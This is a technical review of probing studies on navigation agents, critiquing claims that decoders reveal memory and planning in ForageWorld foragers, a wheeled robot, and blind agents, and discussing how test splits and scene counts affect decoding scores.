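Results from agents with other sensors may differ too. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied 262 episodes with a fast-moving physical robot whose memory encodes the area it has explored, including any dead ends. Scoring decoding accuracy separately on detours would show whether a robot that senses its surroundings also loses dead ends from its memory.

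## Foraging agents: ridge regression on past and future position

Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld, a grid world, to study foraging. Unlike the blind agents, which received their exact position at every step, the agent in ForageWorld has to work out its position from its own moves and a small view of its surroundings. The researchers decoded its positions up to 100 steps into the past and future from its hidden state, and they interpret this as evidence of memory and planning. But they had also trained the agent, with a separate loss, to output its current position, and without that loss they could not decode past or future positions.

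### The arena and the agent

ForageWorld is a modified version of Craftax, a fast benchmark game for reinforcement learning. Each episode takes place on a new 96 × 96 grid with randomly placed lakes, obstacles and patches of cows. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it. It must eat cows, drink from the lakes and sleep. Predators chase it whenever it comes into their line of sight. A patch runs out of cows and refills slowly, so the agent has to leave and come back later. An episode can last up to 100,000 steps, but the agent usually dies well before that.

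The reward depends on the agent's health, food, drink and energy. If $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the current levels of these four, the reward for a step is

$$r = 0.1 \times \Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} s(x_i)\Big)$$

where $s(x_i)$ is 1 if the level is above 5, −1 if it is below 5, and 0 if it is exactly 5. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 per step, and each level below 5 reduces this by 0.2. The formula contains no reward for exploring, for remembering places or for knowing its own position.

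The agent's memory is a GRU with 512 units. After 3 billion training steps, the agent explores each new arena in loops that start and end at its starting point, each in a new direction. Later in the episode, it walks more directly between food patches it has already found. Agents without a recurrent memory often got stuck in small local loops and died much sooner.

### A loss for knowing the current position

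At every step, the network outputs an action and also an estimate $\hat{p}_t$ of its position relative to the start. A small extra network computes this estimate from the GRU's hidden state. The simulator supplies the true position $p_t$, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + 0.025\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary loss of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the agent from its reward. Both terms train the same GRU, and the position term trains it to encode the agent's coordinates in its hidden state in a form the small network can read. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this a path integration objective because the agent has to track its position by adding up its movements. They tried several weights for the position term and chose 0.025 as a compromise between the agent's performance and the quality of its position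 encoding.

The agents need their true position only during training. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) still call it privileged information in *Forager*, and they write that recurrent agents required it to do well in ForageWorld. "Required" is slightly too strong, because without the position loss the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones.

### What the decoders recover

Simmons-Edler and colleagues froze the trained agents and recorded their hidden states in arenas new to the agents. They fitted the ridge decoders on the first 75% of every episode and tested them on the last 25%, so the data used to fit the decoders included every test arena.

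The decoders predicted allocentric position better than the average-displacement baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. They were more accurate on agents from late in training than on those from early in training. They predicted egocentric position no better than the baseline, but this is weak evidence about whether the agent stores it, because a linear decoder can't multiply a displacement by a function of heading.

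When the researchers then trained agents without the position loss, decoding fell to chance for both past and future positions. They concluded that the agent could not encode its position from the PPO objective alone. *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025), a master's thesis from the same project, reports the same result for a similar agent. *ForageWorld* (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025), an early conference abstract by the team, describes the difference more mildly, calling the representations of past and future locations "clearer" in agents trained to track their position.

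The linear decoder's failure shows that the agents without the position loss don't store their distance and direction from the start as a weighted sum of the 512 units. They may still have spatial memory. They moved around the arena in much the same way as the other agents, so their hidden states may well contain something about where food and water are. They could store it relative to landmarks, for example, or in a form that only an MLP could read.

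### Displacement or position relative to the start?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the decoders' target in two different ways. They describe it in their methods as an allocentric displacement $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$ between the present and a past or future moment, but in their results as the agent's position relative to the origin, the starting cell in the centre of the arena. For example, an agent that has spent the last 50 steps asleep 20 cells east of its start has a displacement of zero over those steps but a position of (20, 0).

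The description in the results is very probably the correct one. The researchers' list of recorded variables includes "Delta X & Y", defined as the agent's position relative to its starting location. The $\Delta$ in the formula therefore seems to mean displacement from the start, not movement over $k$ steps. Berg, who co-wrote the paper, uses the same notation and reports the two targets separately. His main results are for position relative to the start, and they resemble the paper's, with errors below chance up to about 100 steps in either direction.

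Berg's results for displacement are much weaker. At most horizons, the error stayed within the confidence interval of the average displacement. It dipped slightly below that interval only for about the last 20 past steps. He concludes that the hidden state mainly encodes absolute position and only weakly encodes relative movement.

His agent differed from the paper's in having an LSTM instead of a GRU, a view of 7 × 9 cells, and a weight of 0.1 on the position loss, so the result may not transfer exactly. But the paper may report the same finding under another name. Simmons-Edler and colleagues define egocentric coordinates in one place as relative to the agent's body orientation and in another just as relative to the agent. If they moved the origin to the agent without rotating the axes, their egocentric target was displacement, and decoding it stayed at chance.

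### How far the present position goes

We would expect both of Berg's results if the hidden state held the agent's present position and little else about its route. The agent moves at most one cell per step. It stays in place while sleeping, which takes up about 26% of its steps, and spends another 4 or 5% eating and drinking, so it can change cell in at most about 70% of them. That allows about 35 moves in 50 steps, and many of these cancel out when the agent circles a food patch or dodges a predator. Its present position is therefore a fair guess at its position 50 steps earlier or later, a kind of guess that forecasters call persistence.

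A short calculation shows how much persistence can explain. Let $R$ be the agent's typical distance from the start and $D$ its typical displacement over $k$ steps, both as root mean squares. Suppose that $R$ stays about the same throughout the episode and that the agent's average position is the start. The best linear prediction from the present position $p_t$ is then $\rho\,p_t$, where $\rho$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the horizon grows. Its error $E$ satisfies

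$$E^2 = R^2(1-\rho^2) = D^2\left(1 - \frac{D^2}{4R^2}\right), \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{D^2}{2R^2}$$

The same $E$ applies to displacement, because a decoder that can read the present position can subtract it from its prediction. Only the chance level differs: it is $R$ for position (the error from always predicting the start) and $D$ for displacement (the error from always predicting no movement). The table uses $R = 10$ cells.

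| Chance error for displacement ($D$) | Error of a decoder that knows only the present position ($E$) | Chance error for position ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | 2.0 cells | 10 cells |
| 5 cells | 4.8 cells | 10 cells |
| 8 cells | 7.3 cells | 10 cells |
| 10 cells | 8.7 cells | 10 cells |

This decoder has no memory of the route and no access to a plan. At a horizon where the agent has typically moved 5 cells, its position error is still less than half of chance, which could be mistaken for foresight. Its displacement error is only 3% below chance.

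How many steps this lasts depends on how straight the agent walks. At 0.7 moves per step, an agent that always walked straight would be 10 cells away after about 14 steps, while one that picked each direction at random would typically need about 140. The reported range of 50 to 100 steps lies between the two. Ten cells is realistic for Berg's agent, since his position error levels off at about 10 cells at long horizons. For an agent that roams more widely, $R$ is larger and persistence works for longer.

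Persistence also gives equal errors for the past and the future, since $D$ is the same in both directions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report a similar range for both. If the hidden state stored the route, the past should be easier to decode than the future, as it was for the blind agents. Berg found a small dip for the last 20 steps and no matching dip for the future, which fits a short memory of recent movements.

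A direct control would be to fit the same ridge decoders to the agent's two current coordinates instead of its 512 hidden units. If the hidden units predicted past or future position better, the improvement would come from information about the route or the plan. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare their decoders only with the average displacement, so the size of any such improvement is unknown.

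The weak displacement results don't prove that the agent has no plan, either. If the baseline is a plain average of distances, a decoder that always predicted no movement would appear to do worse than chance, because the decoders' score is a root mean squared error, which is never smaller than the corresponding mean. A weak signal about the future could then go unnoticed. A plan might also specify a destination but not an arrival time. An agent heading for a remembered patch might arrive after 30 steps, or after 80 if a predator gets in the way. A decoder for position exactly 50 steps ahead would capture such a plan poorly, but one trained to predict the next patch the agent visits might find it.

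### What emerged from reward alone

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write in their abstract that agents without a world model can show planning-like behaviour "purely through emergent dynamics". In a 2026 article about the work, they call the decoding of future positions "a strong indicator of planning" and find it particularly striking because the agents were never explicitly trained to plan.

The researchers have a point, because the position loss concerns only the present step, and nothing in training requires the agent to give its position 50 steps earlier or later. They also openly describe the loss as the one domain-specific change they made to a standard agent, note that most animals track their position in some way, and report an experiment that shows how much depends on the loss.

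The best evidence for the agents' memory comes from their behaviour, not from the decoders. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents about which food patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. The regression did not include distance, which could explain the preference for recent patches because they are probably also nearby. But Berg added distance to his own version and still found the preference. Badman and colleagues report that agents walked directly to known patches that had been out of view for hundreds of steps.

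Reward alone, without the position loss, could plausibly produce much of this behaviour, including structured exploration and return visits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that removing this loss had little effect on the agents' movement patterns, although Badman and colleagues report that agents trained with it explored more of the arena.

Reward alone did not produce a position code that a linear decoder could read. The agents that had such a code had been given their correct position at every training step. Because of persistence, knowing the present position could then be enough to decode past and future positions over the 50 to 100 steps that the researchers report. The decoding results are therefore weak evidence that spatial memory emerged without being trained, and even weaker evidence of planning.

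The blind agents are a better example of emergence in this respect. They received their current position as an input, but no loss trained them to retain earlier positions. Their decoders recovered displacement over 100 steps with about a third of the baseline's error. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing based on the current position, but persistence alone can't predict this displacement.

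### One decoder for every arena

Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that a single decoder per horizon works for hidden states from many different arenas. They attribute this to the grid's constant size and orientation, and compare the constant orientation to the sense of direction that insects get from polarised light or magnetic fields.

The agent always starts in the centre, so its position relative to the start and its position on the grid differ only by a constant. Its movement actions are also fixed directions on the grid. "Up" changes the same coordinate by the same amount in every arena, whichever way the agent was facing before. To track its position, the agent only has to count:

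$$x_t = \text{moves right} - \text{moves left}, \qquad y_t = \text{moves up} - \text{moves down}$$

After 12 moves to the right, 5 to the left and 3 up, the agent is at (7, 3) in every arena. It must leave blocked moves out of the count, but it can see the obstacles next to it. The task would be harder for an agent that turns and walks forward, because it would have to combine each step with the sine and cosine of its heading.

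The position loss is another reason. The same small output network was trained to estimate the agent's position in 1,024 arenas at a time, and in new ones whenever an agent died. This favours hidden states that represent a given position in the same way in every arena. The output network is itself a decoder that works across arenas, so it isn't surprising that ridge regression can find another.

### Pruned networks and the units behind the decoders

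Animal brains have sparse connections, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested how sparsity affects the agent's memory. Partway through training, they began to prune the GRU, setting the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero until 90% of the weights were zero. The pruned agents performed about as well as the unpruned ones, and the decoders recovered position from them moderately better. Berg also found that position was easier to decode from pruned agents, and suggests that a network with few connections has to represent space more economically.

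To see which units matter to a decoder, Berg multiplied the size of each unit's weight by the standard deviation of the unit's activity:

$$\text{contribution of unit } i \text{ to } x = |A_{1i}|\,\sigma_i$$

A unit's weight alone would be misleading, because a large weight has little effect if the unit's activity hardly changes. A decoder using only the 50 units with the largest contributions was almost as accurate as one using all 512, while a decoder using the 50 with the smallest contributions did no better than chance. The position information that a linear decoder can extract is therefore concentrated in about a tenth of the units.

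Simmons-Edler and colleagues also compared the weights of decoders for past and future position. The two decoders relied on many of the same units at 20 steps but overlapped less at 50, and the separation was clearer in pruned networks than in unpruned ones. They describe the two groups of units as overlapping but functionally modular. Berg observed the opposite effect of pruning. In his pruned network, the same units often contributed to both past and future predictions, while the two sets looked more distinct in the unpruned one. Differences between the agents could explain the disagreement, but Berg's result makes the separation look less like a general effect of sparsity.

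Persistence could also explain why the overlap shrinks at the longer horizon. At 20 steps, the decoders for past and future can both rely on the units that encode the present position, so their weights should be similar. At 50 steps, the present position is less informative, and the fitted weights depend more on weak signals and on chance patterns in the training episodes. The overlap would then shrink even if the network had no separate units for past and future. Fitting two decoders for the same horizon on different sets of episodes would test this. If their weights differed as much as those for past and future do, the apparent modules would be noise.

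## A real robot: predicting its pose six seconds ahead

The blind agents and the foraging agents stand still between decisions. A physical robot that did the same would be slow, so Janny and colleagues studied one that keeps moving while its network chooses the next command. The network therefore has to anticipate where the robot will be. They trained probes on the network's hidden state to predict the robot's pose over the next 20 decisions, a little over six seconds, and they interpret the low errors as evidence that the hidden state contains a plan. The agent drives a real robot, but all the results on predicting its future pose come from simulation.

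### The robot and its training

*Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024) introduced the agent, which steers a wheeled robot through an office building. At each step it receives a camera image, its previous command, the goal's coordinates relative to the starting pose, and a range scan, which gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction. It also receives two estimates of its position and velocity. One comes from adding up the wheels' rotation (odometry) and slowly drifts. The other comes from a separate program that matches laser readings to a map of the building. This estimate doesn't drift, but it arrives less often and has large errors in some places.

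A two-layer GRU with a hidden size of 1,024 combines these inputs, and a linear layer turns the GRU's hidden state into one of 28 commands three times a second. Each command pairs one of four forward speeds, from 0 to 1 m/s, with one of seven turning speeds, from −3 to 3 radians per second.

Janny and colleagues perturbed each of the agent's inputs in turn and found that it relies mainly on odometry and the range scan. *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, an article from NAVER LABS Europe, the laboratory behind this work, reports that the agent ignores its camera completely. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's result that randomly varying the camera images during testing raised the success rate on the robot by about 15%. The article may describe a later version of the agent, or the gain may be partly chance, since each test on the robot had only 20 episodes.

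Simulators for navigation usually move the robot instantly to its next position. Bono and colleagues instead recorded how the real robot responds to commands and fitted a model of its motion. Between two decisions, their simulator updates the forward speed $v$ ten times:

$$\dot v \leftarrow \dot v + \Delta\left(f^2 (v^* - v) - 2\zeta f \dot v\right), \qquad v \leftarrow v + \Delta\, \dot v$$

Here $v^*$ is the commanded speed, $\dot v$ the acceleration and $\Delta$ one thirtieth of a second. The first term in the brackets pushes the speed towards the command, and the second damps the change. The number $f$ sets how quickly the robot responds, and $\zeta$ how far it overshoots. Turning speed follows the same rule. Both speeds use separate values of $f$ and $\zeta$ for speeding up and slowing down.

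Training with the motion model greatly improved the success rate on the real robot. Janny and colleagues' agent, which was trained with it, succeeded in 97.6% of 2,500 simulated episodes and in 92.5% of episodes on the robot, over four rounds of 20 episodes. An agent with the same 28 commands but no motion model in training succeeded in 98.3% of episodes in its own simplified simulator, but in 10% on the robot. To succeed, the robot had to stop within 0.2 m of the goal in simulation and within 1 m in the real world.

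During training, a linear layer on the hidden state also has to predict where the goal is relative to the robot's current pose, and the simulator supplies the correct answer. Like the position loss in ForageWorld, this puts some spatial information directly into the hidden state, so a linear probe should have little trouble finding the direction of the goal.

### Three predictors

The researchers ran the trained agent through 500,000 simulated episodes and recorded its hidden states, commands and poses. Each predictor uses the hidden state at a random moment $t$ to estimate the robot's pose at each of the next 20 steps. Training minimises the squared position error plus the absolute error in the cosine and sine of the heading.

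The simplest predictor has a separate linear layer for each horizon $k$:

$$\hat p_{t+k} = A_k h_t + b_k$$

The second adds the goal $g$ and a single command, which an MLP first converts into features:

$$\hat p_{t+k} = A_k \big[h_t,\ \text{MLP}(a_{t+k-1}, g)\big] + b_k$$

The third is built on the agent's own memory update. Leaving out the GRU's gates and its second layer, the researchers write this update as

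$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + V o_t)$$

where $o_t$ stands for the encoded observations and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. Future observations aren't available to a predictor, so the researchers replace $V o_t$ with the output of an MLP, $\psi$, whose only input is the previous hidden state. Starting from $h'_t = h_t$, they repeat

$$h'_{t+k} = \sigma\big(W h'_{t+k-1} + \psi(h'_{t+k-1})\big), \qquad \hat p_{t+k} = \phi(h'_{t+k})$$

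for 20 steps, and a linear layer $\phi$ reads a pose from each imagined state.

The table gives the errors over 20 steps on 39,000 simulated trajectories, in scenes new to both the agent and the predictors.

| Predictor | Information besides $h_t$ | Position error | Angular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 0.767 m | 0.386 |
| Agent's update rolled forward | None | 0.564 m | 0.342 |
| Linear with goal and one command | $g$ and $a_{t+k-1}$ | 0.441 m | 0.205 |

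Janny and colleagues give no unit for the angular errors. If the unit is radians, the errors are about 22°, 20° and 12°. It is also unclear whether the position errors are for the last step or averaged over all 20. The researchers describe the first position error as a mean error "after 6s", which suggests the last step, but also describe the figures as errors for 20 steps.

The researchers used the 262 episodes on the physical robot for other purposes, such as measuring success rates, testing different speed limits and decoding a map of the 3 × 3 m area around the robot. The physical robot's future pose may be harder to predict than the simulated agent's. In the same test building, SPL was 82.1% in simulation and 61.1% on the robot, so the real robot failed more often and took more roundabout routes.

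Rolling the agent's update forward gives a 26% lower position error than the linear probe. The agent's recurrent weights may contain a usable model of motion, or the improvement may come from using a non-linear predictor. Turning a forward speed and a heading into a displacement requires a product, which a linear probe can't compute. The researchers also trained $\psi$ for this task, and it has three layers of 1,024 units, or around three million weights. It can add almost any correction to $W h$, and could even cancel it. Replacing $W$ with random numbers and retraining $\psi$ would show how much the agent's own weights contribute. Janny and colleagues call the results of this predictor "lukewarm".

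### A command from the future

The predictor with the lowest error is also the only one that receives information from after step $t$. Its extra input, which Janny and colleagues call the previous action, is the action just before the step it predicts. At $k = 1$, this is $a_t$, the command that the agent has just chosen from $h_t$. At $k = 20$, it is $a_{t+19}$, which the agent chooses more than six seconds later, after 19 further observations. The researchers stress that the predictor has no access to observations after step $t$. It does not receive them directly, but $a_{t+19}$ depends on them.

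Even one command can reveal a lot about the robot's pose. The agent commands zero speed and zero turn when it has arrived, so if that is the command at step $t+19$, the robot is probably at the goal. The predictor has the goal's coordinates, so it can then get the position nearly right without using the hidden state. A sharp left turn suggests that the robot is at a corner and its heading is changing to the left, which would help explain why the angular error falls by almost half.

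The goal may also account for some of the improvement. The predictor receives it in a form that an MLP can convert to more useful coordinates, while the linear probe is limited to the form in the hidden state. To separate these effects, one could add the goal alone, and then the goal with the present command $a_t$ at every horizon.

Janny and colleagues describe the two inputs as elementary information about the plan and conclude that providing it helps, which seems right. But they gave this information to the predictor themselves, so the drop from 0.767 m to 0.441 m isn't evidence about the agent's memory.

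### Has the agent learned how the robot moves?

The researchers argue that the errors could be this low only if the agent had learned the robot's dynamics, meaning how it moves in response to commands. They argue that the agent's hidden state must also contain a plan, because the future pose depends on future commands. They also point to plotted examples in which the predicted path changes direction where the true path does.

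Other experiments support the claim about dynamics. In simulation, Janny and colleagues changed the robot's damping, response time or top speed, or added noise to its odometry. To compare these changes on one scale, they used 1,000 five-second command sequences and measured the average distance between the robot's path under the changed conditions and its normal path. For the same average distance between paths, a change in response time or damping reduced success almost as much as noisy odometry did. When they retrained a policy with varying dynamics and gave it the true settings as an extra input, it regained up to 31 percentage points of success.

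NAVER LABS Europe describes a similar case with the physical robot. A safety program slows the robot near obstacles, but the simulator at first did not include it. The robot struggled at doors, needed several attempts and sometimes turned back. After the researchers added the safety program to the simulation and trained the agent with it, the robot hesitated much less.

The researchers interpret these results to mean that the agent forecasts its next pose from its last command and then corrects the forecast using its sensors, much like a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. The experiments show that the agent's behaviour is tuned to one particular robot, but that tuning doesn't require a forecast. An agent could learn to brake 1 m before a wall because that worked in training, without representing where it will be a second later.

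### Does a low error require a plan?

The claim about a plan is harder to defend. One could guess the robot's future pose without a plan by assuming either that it continues at its present velocity, which the agent receives as an input, or that it heads for the goal, whose relative position is in the hidden state as a result of training. Janny and colleagues report neither baseline and compare the three predictors only with one another.

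In simulation, the agent's average speed was probably around 0.6 m/s, judging from its SPL of 82.3% and its score of 52.5% on the equivalent measure for time instead of distance. That is 0.2 m per step, or 4 m in 20 steps. The table shows how far off a constant-velocity forecast would be at that speed on three idealised routes.

| Route over the next 20 steps | Error at step 20 | Average error over all 20 steps |
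|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 m | 0 m |
| Straight for 10 steps, then a stop | 2 m | 0.55 m |
| Straight for 10 steps, then a right-angle turn | 2.83 m | 0.78 m |

If the linear probe's 0.767 m is an average over all 20 steps, the constant-velocity forecast would do about as well even if the robot turned a corner in every trajectory. If 0.767 m is the error at the last step, the forecast would match it if roughly one trajectory in four had such a turn and the rest were straight. Real routes are messier, so we can't use these figures to predict the baseline's score, but they show that a forecast could reach an error of 0.767 m without a plan.

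The predicted changes of direction have a similar problem. Suppose the robot is rolling towards a wall 2 m ahead, with an opening on the left and the goal beyond it. The range scan shows both the wall and the opening. After training on hundreds of thousands of episodes, a probe can learn that the robot turns left in this situation, whether or not the agent has already decided to turn. A control probe trained only on the observations would measure how much of the robot's future movement can be predicted this way.

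*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes such a control for an agent that plays Sokoban. Linear probes on the agent's memory predicted its actions up to ten steps ahead better than observation-only probes, but not by much. The researchers still conclude from other evidence that the agent plans. They explain that its memory can hold several planned paths at once, and that it is usually unclear which one the agent will take. An agent may therefore be planning even when probes on its memory have only a small advantage over probes on the observation. Without that comparison, a low prediction error is not enough to show that an agent plans.

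A better test would focus on places where the simple guesses fail, such as a junction with two routes of similar length or a spot where the route to the goal first leads away from it. If the probe could predict the robot's turn there before the robot began it, and did so better than the observation-only control, the hidden state would have to contain information about the choice.

The hidden states can help an agent look ahead even if they contain no plan. In *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*, Park, Racca and colleagues (2026) adapted the same agent to move among people and gave it a memory of up to 512 past situations. When something turns out much better or worse than expected during training, the system saves the hidden state from six steps (about two seconds) earlier, along with the command and a score for the outcome. If the agent later reaches a similar hidden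 state, it retrieves the score and can still change course. They report that this helps the agent deal with rare but serious events such as collisions with people. The method depends on similar hidden states leading to similar outcomes two seconds later, which could be true just because the situations are alike.

### Tunnel vision

Janny and colleagues also looked for plans beyond the next few seconds, but write that their experiments "failed to provide evidence for correct long-term plans". Instead, they observed what they call tunnel vision, in which the agent sets off along routes that a person could quickly dismiss. In one episode it turned into an area with no way through to the goal. Most of the obstruction was visible from the starting position, and a person would have guessed that the hidden part was blocked too. The agent usually notices when it is stuck and finds another way, so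 the main effect is a longer path.

The researchers compared the physical robot's decisions with those of a planner that had a floor plan. The two tended to agree near doors. But the robot failed all three attempts at one leg of the course, where the walking distance was much longer than the straight-line distance.

An agent that mostly heads for the goal would behave like this, and its route over the next six seconds would often be easy to predict from the direction of the goal alone. This makes the missing goal-heading baseline more important. If the agent does ignore its camera, it might also have more trouble recognising distant dead ends. NAVER LABS Europe lists long-term planning from vision among its next challenges.

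The researchers do find hints of something longer-range in the critic, a part of the network that PPO trains to estimate the agent's future reward from the hidden state. In one episode, people blocked the door on the robot's chosen route. The estimate fell as the robot tried a way round to the south, and became negative when glass panels stopped it there. The estimate jumped as soon as the robot gave up on that route and turned back, well before it reached the goal, so the hidden state apparently reflected the change of strategy. However, this is a single episode that the researchers interpreted afterwards. The critic also outputs only one number, and because the agent earns reward for progress towards the goal, a high estimate predicts progress without showing which route the robot will take.

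## Testing decoders on scenes they have not seen: what goes wrong

The decoders for the blind agents and the predictors for the robot's agent both worked in scenes new to both the agent and the decoder. Many decoding scores come from easier tests. Researchers may hold out random frames, the last part of each episode, whole episodes or whole scenes for testing, and each choice lets the decoder use different shortcuts.

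### From random frames to whole scenes

Holding out random frames is the most lenient option, because neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. A recurrent network usually carries much of its hidden state over from one step to the next, and the right answer barely changes either. For two neighbouring steps, the displacements at horizon $k$ differ by

$$d_{t+1,k} - d_{t,k} = (s_{t+1+k} - s_{t+k}) - (s_{t+1} - s_t)$$

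The correct answers for two neighbouring steps differ by two single-step movements, each at most 0.25 m for a blind agent, so they are never more than 0.5 m apart. If researchers put a random 80% of steps in the training set, 96% of the test steps have a direct neighbour in it. A decoder could then find the most similar training state and copy its answer. It would usually be off by less than 0.5 m, which is half the error that real decoders make for positions 100 steps back in new houses, without learning a general rule for reading positions from hidden states.

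*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduces LeWorldModel, a world model that turns each image into a vector of 192 numbers. The images show TwoRoom, an arena with two rooms and one door, where a red marker represents the agent. Singh split 4,000 frames at random, fitted a ridge probe for the agent's position on 80% of them, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.9977. R² is the share of the variance in position that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. If the agent's positions are spread evenly over the arena, which is about 192 units wide, this R² means a typical error of under 3 units in each coordinate.

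Near-identical training frames probably explain little of that score. The frames come from 10,000 episodes averaging 92 frames each, so only about 3% of test frames should have a training frame within five steps. The shared arena matters more, because every episode takes place in the same two rooms. The probe could learn where each picture belongs in this arena without learning anything that applies to another. Testing in one arena was enough for Singh to check a published claim about that arena. But the score only measures how the model encodes a single image, so it doesn't show what a navigator remembers.

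Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested their ForageWorld decoders on the last 25% of each episode to avoid near-copies of training states. With this split, only states close to the boundary have neighbours in the training data. The targets still overlap somewhat. If the boundary is at step 3,000, a decoder tested at step 3,050 on the position 100 steps earlier has a target from step 2,950, which is in the training part. Leaving out $k$ steps around the boundary would prevent this, but the researchers mention no such gap.

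The arena is again the larger problem, because both parts of an episode have the same lakes and obstacles. If the hidden state represents a lake of a particular shape, a decoder could learn that this lake is 20 cells east of the start. A ridge decoder with 1,026 adjustable numbers can't learn many such facts, and the researchers also varied the number of arenas to check that the decoder didn't depend on them. Fitting the decoder on some arenas and testing it on others would be a more direct check, and an easy one, since a program generates the arenas. Splitting episodes can also make the test harder, because the agents mostly explore early in an episode and revisit known food patches later.

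Holding out whole episodes removes the boundary. In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) did this with a policy that steers a small wheeled robot towards objects in a simulated room. They recorded 53,556 states from 215 episodes and fitted linear probes to a layer of the policy's network. The probes predicted the goal's position relative to the robot with an R² of 1.000, and its direction with an average error of 0.03°.

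This near-perfect result is unsurprising because the policy receives the goal's relative position as an input. The network also isn't recurrent, so it has no memory to decode. No split, however strict, can reveal this kind of problem, because the policy receives that input in every episode.

Episodes in the same room also share its furniture. Subedi and colleagues' probe decoded the distance to the nearest obstacle with an R² of 0.989. The policy receives the distances to 50 obstacles, and finding the smallest is a nonlinear operation. The network may have computed it, but if all the episodes came from a single room, the probe could also do well by learning which places are close to furniture. The paper doesn't report which room or rooms the episodes came from.

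The strictest option is to hold out whole scenes, as Wijmans and colleagues did. What their decoders learned about a particular training house doesn't help in the test houses. The agent hadn't trained in the test houses either, so its weights couldn't contain their layouts. A scene can be new to the agent but not to the decoder, or the other way round, so a paper needs to state whether the test scenes were new to each.

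| Held-out data | Example | Test scene new to the agent or model? | Test scene new to the decoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | TwoRoom | No | No |
| Ends of episodes | ForageWorld | Yes | No |
| Whole episodes | LCLA | Not reported | Not reported |
| Whole scenes | Blind agents | Yes | Yes |

### Why the number of scenes limits certainty

A test on thousands of episodes can still be a small test if they all come from a few houses. Suppose a decoder's average error varies between houses with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and between episodes in the same house with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. With $S$ houses and $n$ episodes in each, the standard error of the overall average is

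$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{S\,n}}$$

Adding more episodes per house shrinks only the second term. The table uses made-up values of 0.3 m for $\sigma_s$ and 1 m for $\sigma_e$. Its first row uses the same numbers of houses and episodes as the blind agents' navigation test.

| Houses | Episodes per house | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 56 | 1,008 | 0.077 m |
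| 18 | 560 | 10,080 | 0.071 m |
| 180 | 56 | 10,080 | 0.024 m |

Using ten times as many houses cuts the standard error by two thirds. The same increase in episodes per house hardly reduces it, and adding frames from the same episodes helps even less.

A significance test that treats episodes in the same house as independent overstates the evidence about new houses. This may apply to the p-value of at most 0.00001 that Wijmans and colleagues report when they compare maps decoded from trained and untrained agents over 5,000 episodes. Comparing one average per house would be fairer and could still give a clear result. If the trained agent gave a better map in all 18 houses, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of $2/2^{18}$, or about 0.000008.

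The number of trained networks tested also matters. Singh tested whether a planner that used the TwoRoom model reached goals in the other room less often than equally distant goals in the same room. In 110 matched pairs of episodes fixed in advance, the planner reached 79.1% of same-room goals and 40.0% of other-room goals (p ≈ 0.00000003). With another trained version of the model, it reached 14.5% of same-room goals and 20.9% of other-room goals. The p-value was correct for the first version but did not measure variation between versions. Similarly, a decoder's score on one agent does not measure how much scores vary between agents.

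### Choosing a decoder on the test data

If researchers use the same data for early stopping and for the final score, the score comes out slightly too good. Suppose 20 versions of a decoder, saved during training, are equally good, but their measured errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The lowest of the 20 errors will on average be about 0.04 m below the true error. The effect may be smaller in practice because consecutive versions resemble each other and are tested on the same houses. It grows if researchers also use the test set to choose the number of layers, the learning rate and the penalty.

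Wijmans and colleagues used "the validation dataset" both to decide when to stop training their map decoder and to build the data for evaluating it. The houses were still new to the agent, and the decoder's weights were not fitted to them directly, but its stopping point was chosen using them.

They used "the validation set" to decide when to stop training the position decoders and tested them on "held-out scenes", but did not state whether the two sets contained the same houses. A bias of a few centimetres from reusing houses would hardly affect the comparison between an error of 1.0 m and a baseline of 3.2 m, but it could matter for small differences, such as those between two decoder designs.

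Batch normalisation can also make early stopping unreliable. During testing, a batch normalisation layer uses a stored average and spread instead of the current batch's. In some of Singh's models the stored spread was so small that slight changes in the weights multiplied the validation loss by up to 300. The model saved for its lowest validation loss was therefore the one whose stored values happened to fit best. Recomputing the stored values from training data, without changing any weights, lowered one model's loss from 4.60 to 0.0086. The blind-agent decoders also use batch normalisation. Nothing suggests that they had this fault, but comparing their error in training mode and test mode on the same data would be an easy check.

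### When test scenes differ from training scenes

Even with a clean split, the average error can change from one set of scenes to another for reasons unrelated to memory. Suppose a decoder is off by 0.5 m on straight stretches and by 2 m on winding ones. Its average error is 0.8 m in a house where 80% of the test pairs come from straight stretches, and 1.25 m in a house where only half do, although its error on each kind of path is the same in both houses. Reporting the two kinds separately, or giving them the same weight in every house, would remove the difference.

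The blind-agent experiments may include a shift like this. Of the 483 training houses, 85% come from the Gibson collection, but the map decoder's test houses come from Matterport3D. If houses in one collection tend to be larger or have more winding routes, the test results will reflect that difference as well as the decoder's ability to handle a new house.

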